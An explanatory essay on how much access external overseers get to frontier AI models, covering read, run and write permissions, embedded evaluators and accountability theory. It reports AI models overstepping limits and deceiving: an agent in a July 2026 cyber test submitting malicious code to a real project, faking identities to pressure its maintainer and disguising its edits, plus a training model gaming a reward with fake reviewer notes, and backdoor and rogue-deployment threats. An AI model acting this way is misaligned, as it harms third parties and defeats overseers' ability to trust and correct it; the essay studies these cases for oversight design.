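# Read-only versus write access to frontier models for external overseers

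## Who inspects frontier models, and what there is to inspect

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and these developers keep much of what they know about their models private. External overseers are people or organizations outside the developer who examine its models or practices, such as private evaluators, government institutes, regulators and academic researchers. People disagree about how much access developers should give them. One possible compromise is to give overseers extensive read access without letting them change anything.

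Suppose a developer lets an outside team read a model's weights and training records but not change them. The team cannot retrain the model, switch it off or delay its release, but it can tell other people what it finds. How much power this gives the team depends on who those people are and what they can do with the information. The inspection makes the developer accountable if the developer must explain itself to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. If the team's findings, or the prospect of their publication, determine in practice what the developer does next, the team is steering the developer, even though nobody gave it authority to make decisions. Where accountability becomes steering depends a good deal on what the team inspects and whom it works for.

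### The things an overseer can look at

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them. Nobody can tell from reading the weights that a model will lie to its user or help with a bioweapon. An overseer who has only the file can do fairly modest things, such as confirming that the model under test is the one customers use, or finding where two versions differ. The weights are valuable mainly for what a person can compute with them, which is also why developers guard them so closely, since anyone with a copy more or less has the model.

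Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. Researchers train small detectors, called probes, on activations to identify internal states associated with, for example, honesty or lying. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that probes may help detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Activations exist only while someone runs the model, so an overseer cannot obtain them just by reading the model's files.

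A gradient shows how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower some score. Developers use gradients to train models, but an overseer can compute them without changing the weights, for instance to search for the inputs most likely to break a safeguard.

Training data covers the text, code and images the model learned from, as well as the human ratings and practice tasks used in its later training. An overseer can use it to infer what hazardous knowledge the model probably has, and to check whether the developer filtered out what it claims to have filtered out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR but was writing for herself, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend), but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the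 models to game them. Her complaint was about opaque evidence more broadly, but training records are the obvious place to check for this kind of gaming.

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. An overseer who has a series of them can find when a behaviour appeared and connect it with what the developer was training the model on at the time, which isn't possible with only the finished model.

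Many models also write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI let several outside organisations read it when they tested GPT-5. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that those assessors could identify sandbagging or scheming (the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend) that might have left no other trace. This source of evidence may not last. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning no person can read.

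Monitoring logs record what AI agents did on the company's own systems and which of their actions its monitoring software flagged. They come closest to showing how a model behaves in real work, provided the agents could not tamper with them. METR's *Updates* for October 2026 warn about AI systems that cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and call for such recording tools to be treated as security-critical.

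### Who the overseers are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has published more than a dozen evaluations of frontier models. It is funded mostly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies do give it large quantities of free tokens, the units in which they normally charge for model use. In the six months to August 2026, it raised around $71 million in commitments. It publishes its conclusions, except for anything a developer has the right to redact.

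Apollo Research, another private evaluator, specialises in scheming. It sees the outsider's job a little differently, as reviewing sensitive internals and reporting only the conclusion, which lends credibility to the developer's claim without revealing its secrets. Apollo Research concedes that developers will always know their own training runs better than an outsider could. But it argues that developers have little commercial reason to become expert at detecting scheming, because this doesn't set their products apart. An evaluator that works across several companies can build that expertise.

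Developers commonly pay other evaluators too. OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment or subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result, but it also reviews and approves what the assessors publish. Consultancies and contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients, who presumably pay for the work and receive the report.

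Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both answer to the government departments that house them. They have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers. The European AI Office is a regulator responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act. Academics are funded by salaries and grants, report to their colleagues through publication, and usually work with what is publicly available. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, that most outside assessors do the same. They consider such work valuable but insufficient, because public material rarely shows the conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

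An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still not be independent of it. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies. She cited a lead outside investigator of a serious OpenAI incident, whose husband had since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the same names recur across the boards and staff of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' association. He traces much of those organisations' growth to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

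Some of this is hard to avoid in a field where few people know how to test a frontier model and most of them have worked with one another. It is a weak reason to reject a particular finding, but a better reason to adopt the rules that Brundage and colleagues want, which are compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. The disclosures should also cover the free tokens, because an organisation that uses them for its research depends on the companies it examines, even if it receives no money from them.

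### The access ladder

Evaluators usually describe their access by how far into the model it goes. With black-box access, they can send the model inputs and see its outputs, sometimes along with the chain of thought. With grey-box access, they also get some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, they get full access to the internals. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: training data, code, documents, logs and staff. METR had fairly extensive outside-the-box access when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, drawing on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

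One type of access does not easily make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour, is very hard to find from inputs and outputs, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Apollo Research (2026) gives a more recent reason for wanting white-box access. Models increasingly show evaluation awareness, which means they can tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test. If they do, clean outputs are weaker evidence than they seem, and the evaluator needs some way to check what happened inside the model.

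In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues grouped these forms of access into three levels. They were trying to define the "appropriate" access that companies should give external evaluators under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which leaves the term largely undefined.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Black-box use before release; checkpoints; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Further training (fine-tuning) on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing; full access to the filters |
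| Training data | Topics and sources left out; hazardous topics left in; subjects of safety training | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and of how the developer selected them |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

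This scheme is awkward to apply to a read-only overseer because it ranks access by depth and mixes inspection with alteration. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, yet it appears at AL2, a level below the full view of activations. The white-box level includes changing the model's internal states as well as viewing them. A read-only overseer could therefore see everything viewable at AL3 and still lack a permission that belongs to AL2.

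Outsiders had seen much less than that. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of external evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, no frontier company that had disclosed training data beyond the AL1 summary, and none that had allowed evaluators more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies had granted some parts of AL2. OpenAI had at times let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data and see word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked. The survey is based on public information, so it may understate what companies granted in private. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits by how much confidence they justify, reached a similar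 conclusion the same month, placing the best current practice at the lowest of their four grades.

Most of the evidence for white-box methods therefore comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. An academic with enough computing power can examine an open model more thoroughly than invited evaluators were able to examine Claude or GPT-5.

### From finished models to employee-level access

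The list of METR's evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then called ARC Evals and was a project of another nonprofit. For the next two years, developers typically made a late checkpoint available shortly before release, and evaluators tested what it could do. In January 2025, METR argued that testing just before release is too late, because the developer is already using the model internally and it can be dangerous there. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has likewise recommended testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when a model still in training overtakes the previous best.

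During 2025, external inspectors began checking developers' reasoning about their models as well as testing the models. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it, an experiment that few outside organisations had the infrastructure to repeat. OpenAI instead asked outsiders to criticise the method and results, and changed its procedure in response. METR similarly reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2025.

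Access widened again in 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies were using them. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A METR employee also spent three weeks that spring attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

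In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei was worried that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. His plan includes evaluators because a promise to slow down does little good if nobody can check it, and he calls embedding them the key step for verifiability. The evaluators would confirm that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training pipelines and processes as well as of completed models.

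He also points to a limit of Anthropic's own disclosures. The company's published reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with an employee's view can notice omissions that a reader of the reports cannot.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is limited because a bank supervisor belongs to an authority that can give the bank orders, and METR has no such power.

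*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported fairly strong terms for the pledge: permanent access, equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and a right to publish without the company's editorial control. But "employee-like" does not specify a level of access, because employees of one company differ widely in what they are allowed to access, and a risk team may or may not have access to the weights. Cotra's doubt applies at any level of access. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science, which has no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control.

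The arrangement began within weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. By then it had also signed a White House accord with a similar pledge, and OpenAI followed with its own pilot in November. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), reported that the METR team had six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

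That right soon mattered when, on 5 November, METR published a high-access assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could say where they relied on material it had to leave out. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. The assessors had seen far more than any earlier reader of Anthropic's reports, but the public had to trust their account of much of it.

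## Reading, running, copying and changing a model

Computer security has more exact terms for access than "employee-like". Most of them also suit AI models, although "read" is harder to apply.

### Three permissions and four objects

A computer's access rules pair an action with an object. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *access type* as a "privilege to perform action on an object" and gives examples including reading, writing and executing. Portland State University's teaching notes, *Access Control and Authorization*, add the subject, meaning whoever or whatever makes the request. Rutgers University's *Protection and the Operating System* explains that, for an ordinary file, read permission is the right to view the contents, write permission is the right to change them, and execute permission is the right to run the file as a program.

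Read access to a frontier model lets an external overseer inspect weights, activations, training data or records without altering them. Run access lets the overseer give the model inputs and have it produce outputs or act. Write access lets the overseer alter the model, its training or its safeguards.

These permissions mean little unless they specify what they apply to. The model in use serves customers or the developer's own staff. A test copy is separate, so changing it does not affect the model in use. The training run is the process that produces the next model, including its data, practice tasks and scoring rules. Safeguards are the filters that block dangerous requests, and monitors are the software that tracks what the model does.

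| Object | Read | Run | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | View its weights and records of its use | Send it inputs; record its activations | Change its weights or activations; withdraw it from use |
| Test copy | View its weights | Send it inputs; let it act in a test environment | Fine-tune it; change its activations during a run |
| Training run | View the data, code, scoring rules and logs | Run a saved checkpoint | Add or remove data; change the scoring; stop the run or return it to an earlier checkpoint |
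| Safeguards and monitors | View the filters' rules and the logs | Send test inputs to see what the filters block | Loosen, tighten or switch off a filter; delete logs |

For an overseer of a training run, "running" the model means only running a checkpoint that training has already produced. Continuing the training counts as writing because it creates new weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) illustrates the difference between reading a training run and writing to it. In February 2026, the company noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, and changed the practice tasks. An overseer with read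 access could have spotted the notes and reported them, but would have needed write access to roll back the run.

### Borderline cases

Computing gradients is a form of reading. A training step computes the gradient ∇L(w), where w is the model's weights and L is the score that training tries to lower. It then replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. An overseer who stops after computing the gradient leaves w unchanged. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts researchers' interactions with models into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and obtaining background information, and it likewise counts computing gradients as inspecting so long as nobody applies the resulting updates.

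Recording activations is also reading, though the overseer needs run access to produce them. Training a probe on those activations changes the probe's weights, not the model's. Bucknall and Trager point out that the overseer may not need to see the activations, since it could submit a probe for training and get back only the result. If the developer later installs that probe as a monitor on the deployed model, the developer has changed its own safeguards, and the overseer still has no write access to them.

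A steering vector is harder to classify as read or write access. It is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations during a run to strengthen or weaken some trait in its output. If the activations at some point are h, the model continues with h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. The weights on disk never change and the effect ends with the run, so nothing is written in the file-system sense. But the model's output may be quite different than it would be without the vector. Bucknall and Trager classify such changes as modifying, along with ablation, in which a researcher sets part of the model to zero or to its average value to see how the output changes. That seems right, because anyone able to add vectors to the model in use could change what every customer receives without touching the weights. An overseer who adds a vector to a test copy has temporary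 write access to that copy.

Fine-tuning a test copy is write access to that copy, but the term "white-box access" sometimes includes it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes white-box access in one place as the unrestricted ability to observe a system's inner workings, and in another as including the ability to fine-tune it. Including fine-tuning has a practical purpose, since it can bring out harmful abilities that stay dormant in ordinary use. A developer could grant everything in the narrower description and still refuse fine-tuning, so a contract that promises "white-box access" should say whether that includes fine-tuning.

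Testers also often want a model without its usual filters. If the developer supplies a test copy with the filters off, the tester has only run access. If the tester can turn the filters on and off itself, it has write access to the safeguards around its own runs, but not to those that protect the public.

Submitting training data can be write access or merely advice. In computer security, "append" is a separate permission that lets a user add to a file without changing what is already there. An overseer whose examples go straight into the training run has this kind of permission, and its additions change the weights because the model trains on them. More often, an auditor reports the failures it found and the developer decides whether to train on them. The auditor then has no write access, but it may have some influence over the next model. Casper and colleagues say that one benefit of white-box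 attacks is that they produce stronger examples of failure for the developer to use.

The last case is an overseer who chooses the tests a developer will train against. The overseer alters nothing and the developer does all the training, but the choice of tests can still greatly affect how the model behaves. To produce bad behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice tasks that it knew a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model did nothing so severe. An overseer would presumably pick better tasks.

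An overseer that chooses the tests steers the training but does not command it if the developer can refuse to train the model to pass them. If a law or contract obliges the developer to train until the model passes, the overseer commands part of the training, even without write permission. The table above doesn't show this because it covers only what people may do to a system, not what they may require others to do.

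### Reading a model can mean taking it

An overseer has to load a model's weights into a computer to do anything useful with them, and loading them makes a copy. If the computer belongs to the overseer, the overseer then has the model. By contrast, an official can read a paper file in a guarded room and leave with only notes and a memory of it. Photocopying the file would be a separate act that a guard might notice.

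Anyone who has a copy of a model can change that copy. Rutgers University explains that a Unix system records a file's permissions on disk and that the file's owner can change them. A user with only read permission cannot alter the original, but can copy its contents into a new file, which that user owns and can edit freely. The developer's "read-only" setting therefore protects only the developer's own file.

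Read-only access therefore depends on whose machines do the computing, what may leave those machines, and what the overseer has promised, rather than on any property of the weights. Casper and colleagues call one version "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any process they like on a system but cannot copy its parameters. By their account, such an auditor can use every technique open to one with full white-box access, including gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning. Developers could enforce the ban on copying with technical interfaces, secure rooms and legal agreements.

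The idea is related to an older one that the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access. In the definition that Bucknall and Trager quote, the developer controls how a user interacts with the system so that the user cannot get around its restrictions "by modifying or reproducing the system". Forbidding both makes sense because a user who can copy the system can modify the copy.

Most research on the insides of models has taken place without such an arrangement. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers in April 2023, and 25 of them tried to explain how models work internally. Of those 25, 14 used a model built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used an openly available one, and two used a mixture. None relied only on a developer's interface. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that most of what was then known about the insides of models came from researchers who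 had the weights and were free to change them. Their work is therefore weak evidence for what an inspector could achieve under tighter rules.

Copying a model and controlling it are separate problems, though they are sometimes confused. An evaluator who retrains a test copy has full control of that copy but none over the model that customers use. Even a thief who stole the weights could not tell the developer what to do with the original. The thief would have their own frontier model, which may be far worse for everyone else, but that is a security failure and calls for different remedies.

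Someone with a copy of a model can still gain limited influence over the original. They can search the copy for as long as they like to find inputs that defeat its safeguards, then try those inputs on the deployed model. Even without permission to change the developer's system, they could get outputs from it that the developer meant to prevent. This is another reason to care who keeps a copy after an inspection ends.

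### The July 2026 test

Running a model that only answers questions is generally more passive than changing it. But many frontier models now work as agents that can write code, browse the web and send messages, so testing one can affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered this in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent tries to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Both choices were common in tests meant to measure the most a model can do. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor,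 a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

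The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents had not escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment in which AISI ran them, and had no need to because they had open internet access. AISI conceded that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this had depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier. It also found that it had misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This can't fully explain the behaviour, though, since the agent did the same in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

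None of this required write access to Mythos 5's weights. Run access was enough, given an open connection and no filters.

AISI's researchers then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They replayed the attack in simulation, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited a summary from just before the attack and let the model continue from it while another program made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. These experiments needed only run access, because editing the summary changed the model's input and not the model itself.

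The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Once about four were included, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued attacking in all 25 replays that included all 16. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it continued in three of 25 replays.

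Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. This evidence is fairly persuasive, but it relies on the model's stated reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

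In 100 further simulated scenarios, several models tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party: Mythos 5 in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude models newer than Mythos 5 did so in 1% of runs or fewer. These newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

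AISI had Mythos 5's full chain of thought and could replay the incident as often as it liked, but it could not say why the model behaved this way. The researchers suspected that training had favoured reasoning that lets a task go ahead, whether or not the evidence supports it, but they lacked the information about training needed to check. Anthropic could test a related idea with its 80 flawed practice tasks. An outsider would need read access to the training run to check the researchers' suspicion, however many times they could run the finished model.

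### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Around the same time, Anthropic was dealing with four other incidents, all in cyber tests built by one outside partner. According to Anthropic, the test materials described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, and it entered real systems. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. On 31 August it published conditions for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards, and said outside testing had resumed under them.

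The default is now a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that acts outside its task. Before a series of runs, testers should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task can be completed as intended, because an agent that can't do so will often look for another way.

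Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which targets, actions and networks are allowed, and to phrase these limits as instructions. If a flaw in the sandbox lets the model reach the internet, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Anthropic suspects that a false statement of this kind led Claude to doubt whether the systems it saw were real. During each run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

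AISI has come to a similar view. It now requires a positive reason to grant internet access, and AISI (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

These conditions seem reasonable, given that a tester's agents might attack third parties. But they weaken the evidence, because a sealed test is less like real use. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes it hard to predict how it would act on a live network. The conditions also let Anthropic set some of the rules for outside tests of its own models, though so far these are mostly rules about containment.

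### A definition of read-only access

A workable definition of read-only access must cover copying and effects on outsiders as well as alteration. From here on, read-only access means that an external overseer can inspect a model's weights, activations, gradients, training data and records, and can run the model in a sealed environment. The overseer cannot keep a copy of the weights, let the model act on anyone outside the test, or alter the model in use, a test copy, the training run or the safeguards. An overseer that may also fine-tune a test copy, or change its activations during a run, has read-only access to the developer's own system and write access to the copy.

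## The argument that inspection gives accountability without command

Read-only access limits what an overseer can do to a model. Whether it also makes the developer accountable depends on what the developer owes the overseer and what happens when the overseer is dissatisfied. Political scientists and lawyers have long studied these questions, mostly in the context of governments.

### What makes a developer accountable

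Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it has done. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgment, and the actor may suffer consequences.

METR's work at Anthropic roughly fits this definition. Anthropic is the actor, METR is a forum, and Anthropic took on much of the obligation voluntarily, which Bovens allows. A developer that publishes a long safety report is being transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a particular body can question it about the report.

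Giving someone access also isn't the same as giving them an explanation. In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2014) uses the example of an estate agent acting for a house buyer. The agent can't tell his client to find out for herself what he has been doing, because he owes her an account she can understand. A developer isn't METR's agent, but the point still applies because Bovens also requires an explanation. A developer could open every file it has and still not account for itself, because weights and logs don't show why it thought a model was safe enough to use.

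Waldron's main distinction is between forensic and agent accountability. In forensic accountability, something like a court judges a person against an existing standard. In agent accountability, the person who employs the agent chooses the standard herself and can dismiss him if she doesn't like his work. An external overseer should be closer to the court, because it is not the developer's employer and would be acting as one if it made up its standards as it went along.

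In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) add that both sides must generally accept the standards and the overseer's right to apply them. They also ask whether the people entitled to hold the powerful to account are those who gave them their power or those affected by their decisions. For an AI company, these are very different groups. Investors gave the company its money, but a dangerous model could harm people who have never dealt with the company. A private evaluator may see itself as acting for those people, although they didn't choose it.

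Scholars disagree about how much punishment accountability requires. The political scientist Andreas Schedler (1999) separates answerability, the duty to inform and justify, from enforcement, the ability to punish. His definition includes punishment for the decision itself. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, argues that the core of accountability requires only a right to punish someone for refusing to explain. Many ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, have only this right. They can go to court to get an answer, but can't penalise a bad decision. Bovens requires some possible consequence, though it may be informal and the body hearing the account need never impose it. Waldron thinks an agent owes an account even when nobody is considering a sanction.

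### Command, and where it begins

Command is the power to decide what the developer or its model will do. It requires a way to make decisions binding. Dunn, in *Situating Democratic Political Accountability* (2012), considers this need basic to any public action. Someone in command doesn't have to persuade anyone. Bovens treats accountability as one of several forms of control. In his account, orders and directives are also forms of control, but they do not in themselves require anyone to explain their conduct.

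A director commands a company, and its auditor helps other people hold the director to account. Suppose the director wants to count a doubtful sale as this year's revenue. The auditor can read the contracts, question the staff and refuse to approve the accounts. Lenders may then raise their rates, and shareholders may remove the director. But the auditor can't cancel the sale or dismiss anyone.

Now suppose the company can't borrow without the auditor's approval, and the auditor says in advance how it wants the company to record the sale. The director still signs the accounts, but the auditor has more or less decided what goes in them. The auditor is steering the company's decision, even though it has gained no new legal power.

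It is harder to say whether a veto, such as a rule that a developer needs an overseer's consent to release a model, is accountability or command. Bovens counts vetoes among the consequences that a forum can impose. Grant and Keohane do not treat a veto as accountability, because they think accountability always works after the fact, by exposing, judging and punishing what someone has done. In their example, the US president's veto is a check on Congress, while impeachment is a way to hold a president accountable. Their distinction is more useful here. An overseer with a veto decides part of what the developer does, even if it can only refuse, so a veto counts as a form of command.

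The timing isn't always so clear. Papadopoulos notes in *An Interactionist View of Accountability* that a forum may watch conduct as it happens, although the accounting mostly comes later. Embedded evaluators do this. If one of them objects to a training run the day before it is due to start, the objection is partly a judgment on the planning and partly advice about what to do next. Bovens describes parliamentary committees that make ministers defend, and sometimes change, their positions before they leave for a European meeting. He admits that the line between holding someone to account and making policy can be thin.

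Lindberg gives another reason to keep command away from the overseer. He argues that only someone with discretion can be accountable, because people can't answer for what they were made to do. The developer therefore has to keep the decision about whether to release a model, because it can't properly answer for a decision the overseer makes.

### The five premises

The argument for read-only oversight can now go into five premises:

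1. Unchecked power over frontier models is dangerous, whether a misaligned model or a person holds it.
2. Inspection reveals what matters about the developer and its models.
3. A developer can allow inspection without giving the overseer the means to change the model.
4. What the overseer reveals has consequences for the developer.
5. The overseer does not thereby decide what the developer does.

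If all five are true, inspection can reduce a real danger by making developers accountable, without putting overseers in command.

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. An executive, an engineer or an official with influence over the company could cause similar trouble by secretly training a model to serve their own aims. In both cases, a system that many people rely on would be following aims they never agreed to and might not know about.

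Grant and Keohane say that accountability should expose two sorts of abuse: using power without authority, and using legitimate power unwisely or unjustly. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network without permission is an example of the first. A board that knowingly releases an unsafe model may be an example of the second. Examining the weights will not reveal what the board knew, so premise 2 depends on access to documents and staff as well as to the model.

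Experiments can test how much inspection reveals, and keeping read-only access from becoming a copy of the model is largely an engineering problem. Premises 4 and 5 depend more on institutions. They also rely on an unlisted premise, that the developer can't end the inspection when the questions become awkward. Lindberg warns that if nobody can sanction them, the people in charge hold themselves to account only as far as they like. This would apply to developers if outside access means "relying solely on their goodwill", as one commenter described it in a discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay on giving outsiders the same models that AI companies use internally.

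### Why overseers should not be able to change the model

If an overseer could fine-tune the model that customers use, one of its employees could plant a backdoor that made the model obey anyone who typed a certain phrase. Customers would notice nothing, and the developer might not either. The employee would then have the kind of hidden control over the model that the overseer was supposed to protect the public from.

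This could happen even if the overseer isn't malicious. Someone could bribe an employee or steal a password, or a government could pressure the organisation. If the overseer uses AI agents in its own work, one of them might also make the change without the overseer's knowledge.

If each organisation with write access has an independent 1% chance per year of someone misusing it, the risk with only the developer is 1%. With the developer and five overseers, each able to act alone, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. The 1% is invented, but the risk would rise with the number of organisations whatever the starting figure.

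If every change instead needs approval from both the developer and one overseer, someone would have to corrupt both, and the chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The true figure would probably be higher, because the two organisations may share former colleagues and answer to the same government. Still, joint approval could well be safer than leaving the developer alone with the model. But it gives the overseer a veto over every change, which premise 5 rules out. The backdoor objection is therefore strong only against overseers who can change a model alone. A supporter of joint approval could accept everything said so far about backdoors and still prefer some shared command.

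Shared control also makes it harder to judge what went wrong. Grant and Keohane point out that citizens can judge their representatives partly because they are distant enough not to be implicated in what the representatives do. An overseer that had helped train a model would lose that distance. If the model later caused harm, the developer could blame the overseer's changes, and the overseer would be investigating itself. Bovens describes a related "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who is responsible for a decision because many people contributed to it.

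A read-only overseer can still do damage by leaking secrets or writing a dishonest report. But the developer can dispute a dishonest report, and another evaluator can repeat the tests. If an overseer with write access makes a hidden change to a model, the change may affect the model's behavior for months before anyone discovers it.

### The trouble with only being able to watch

The best argument for giving overseers more power is that they could act faster in an emergency. The UK AI Security Institute could halt its July 2026 runs quickly because it was in charge of the test. If its staff had noticed similar trouble while inspecting a developer's own system with read-only access, they would have had to find someone at the company and persuade them to act, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

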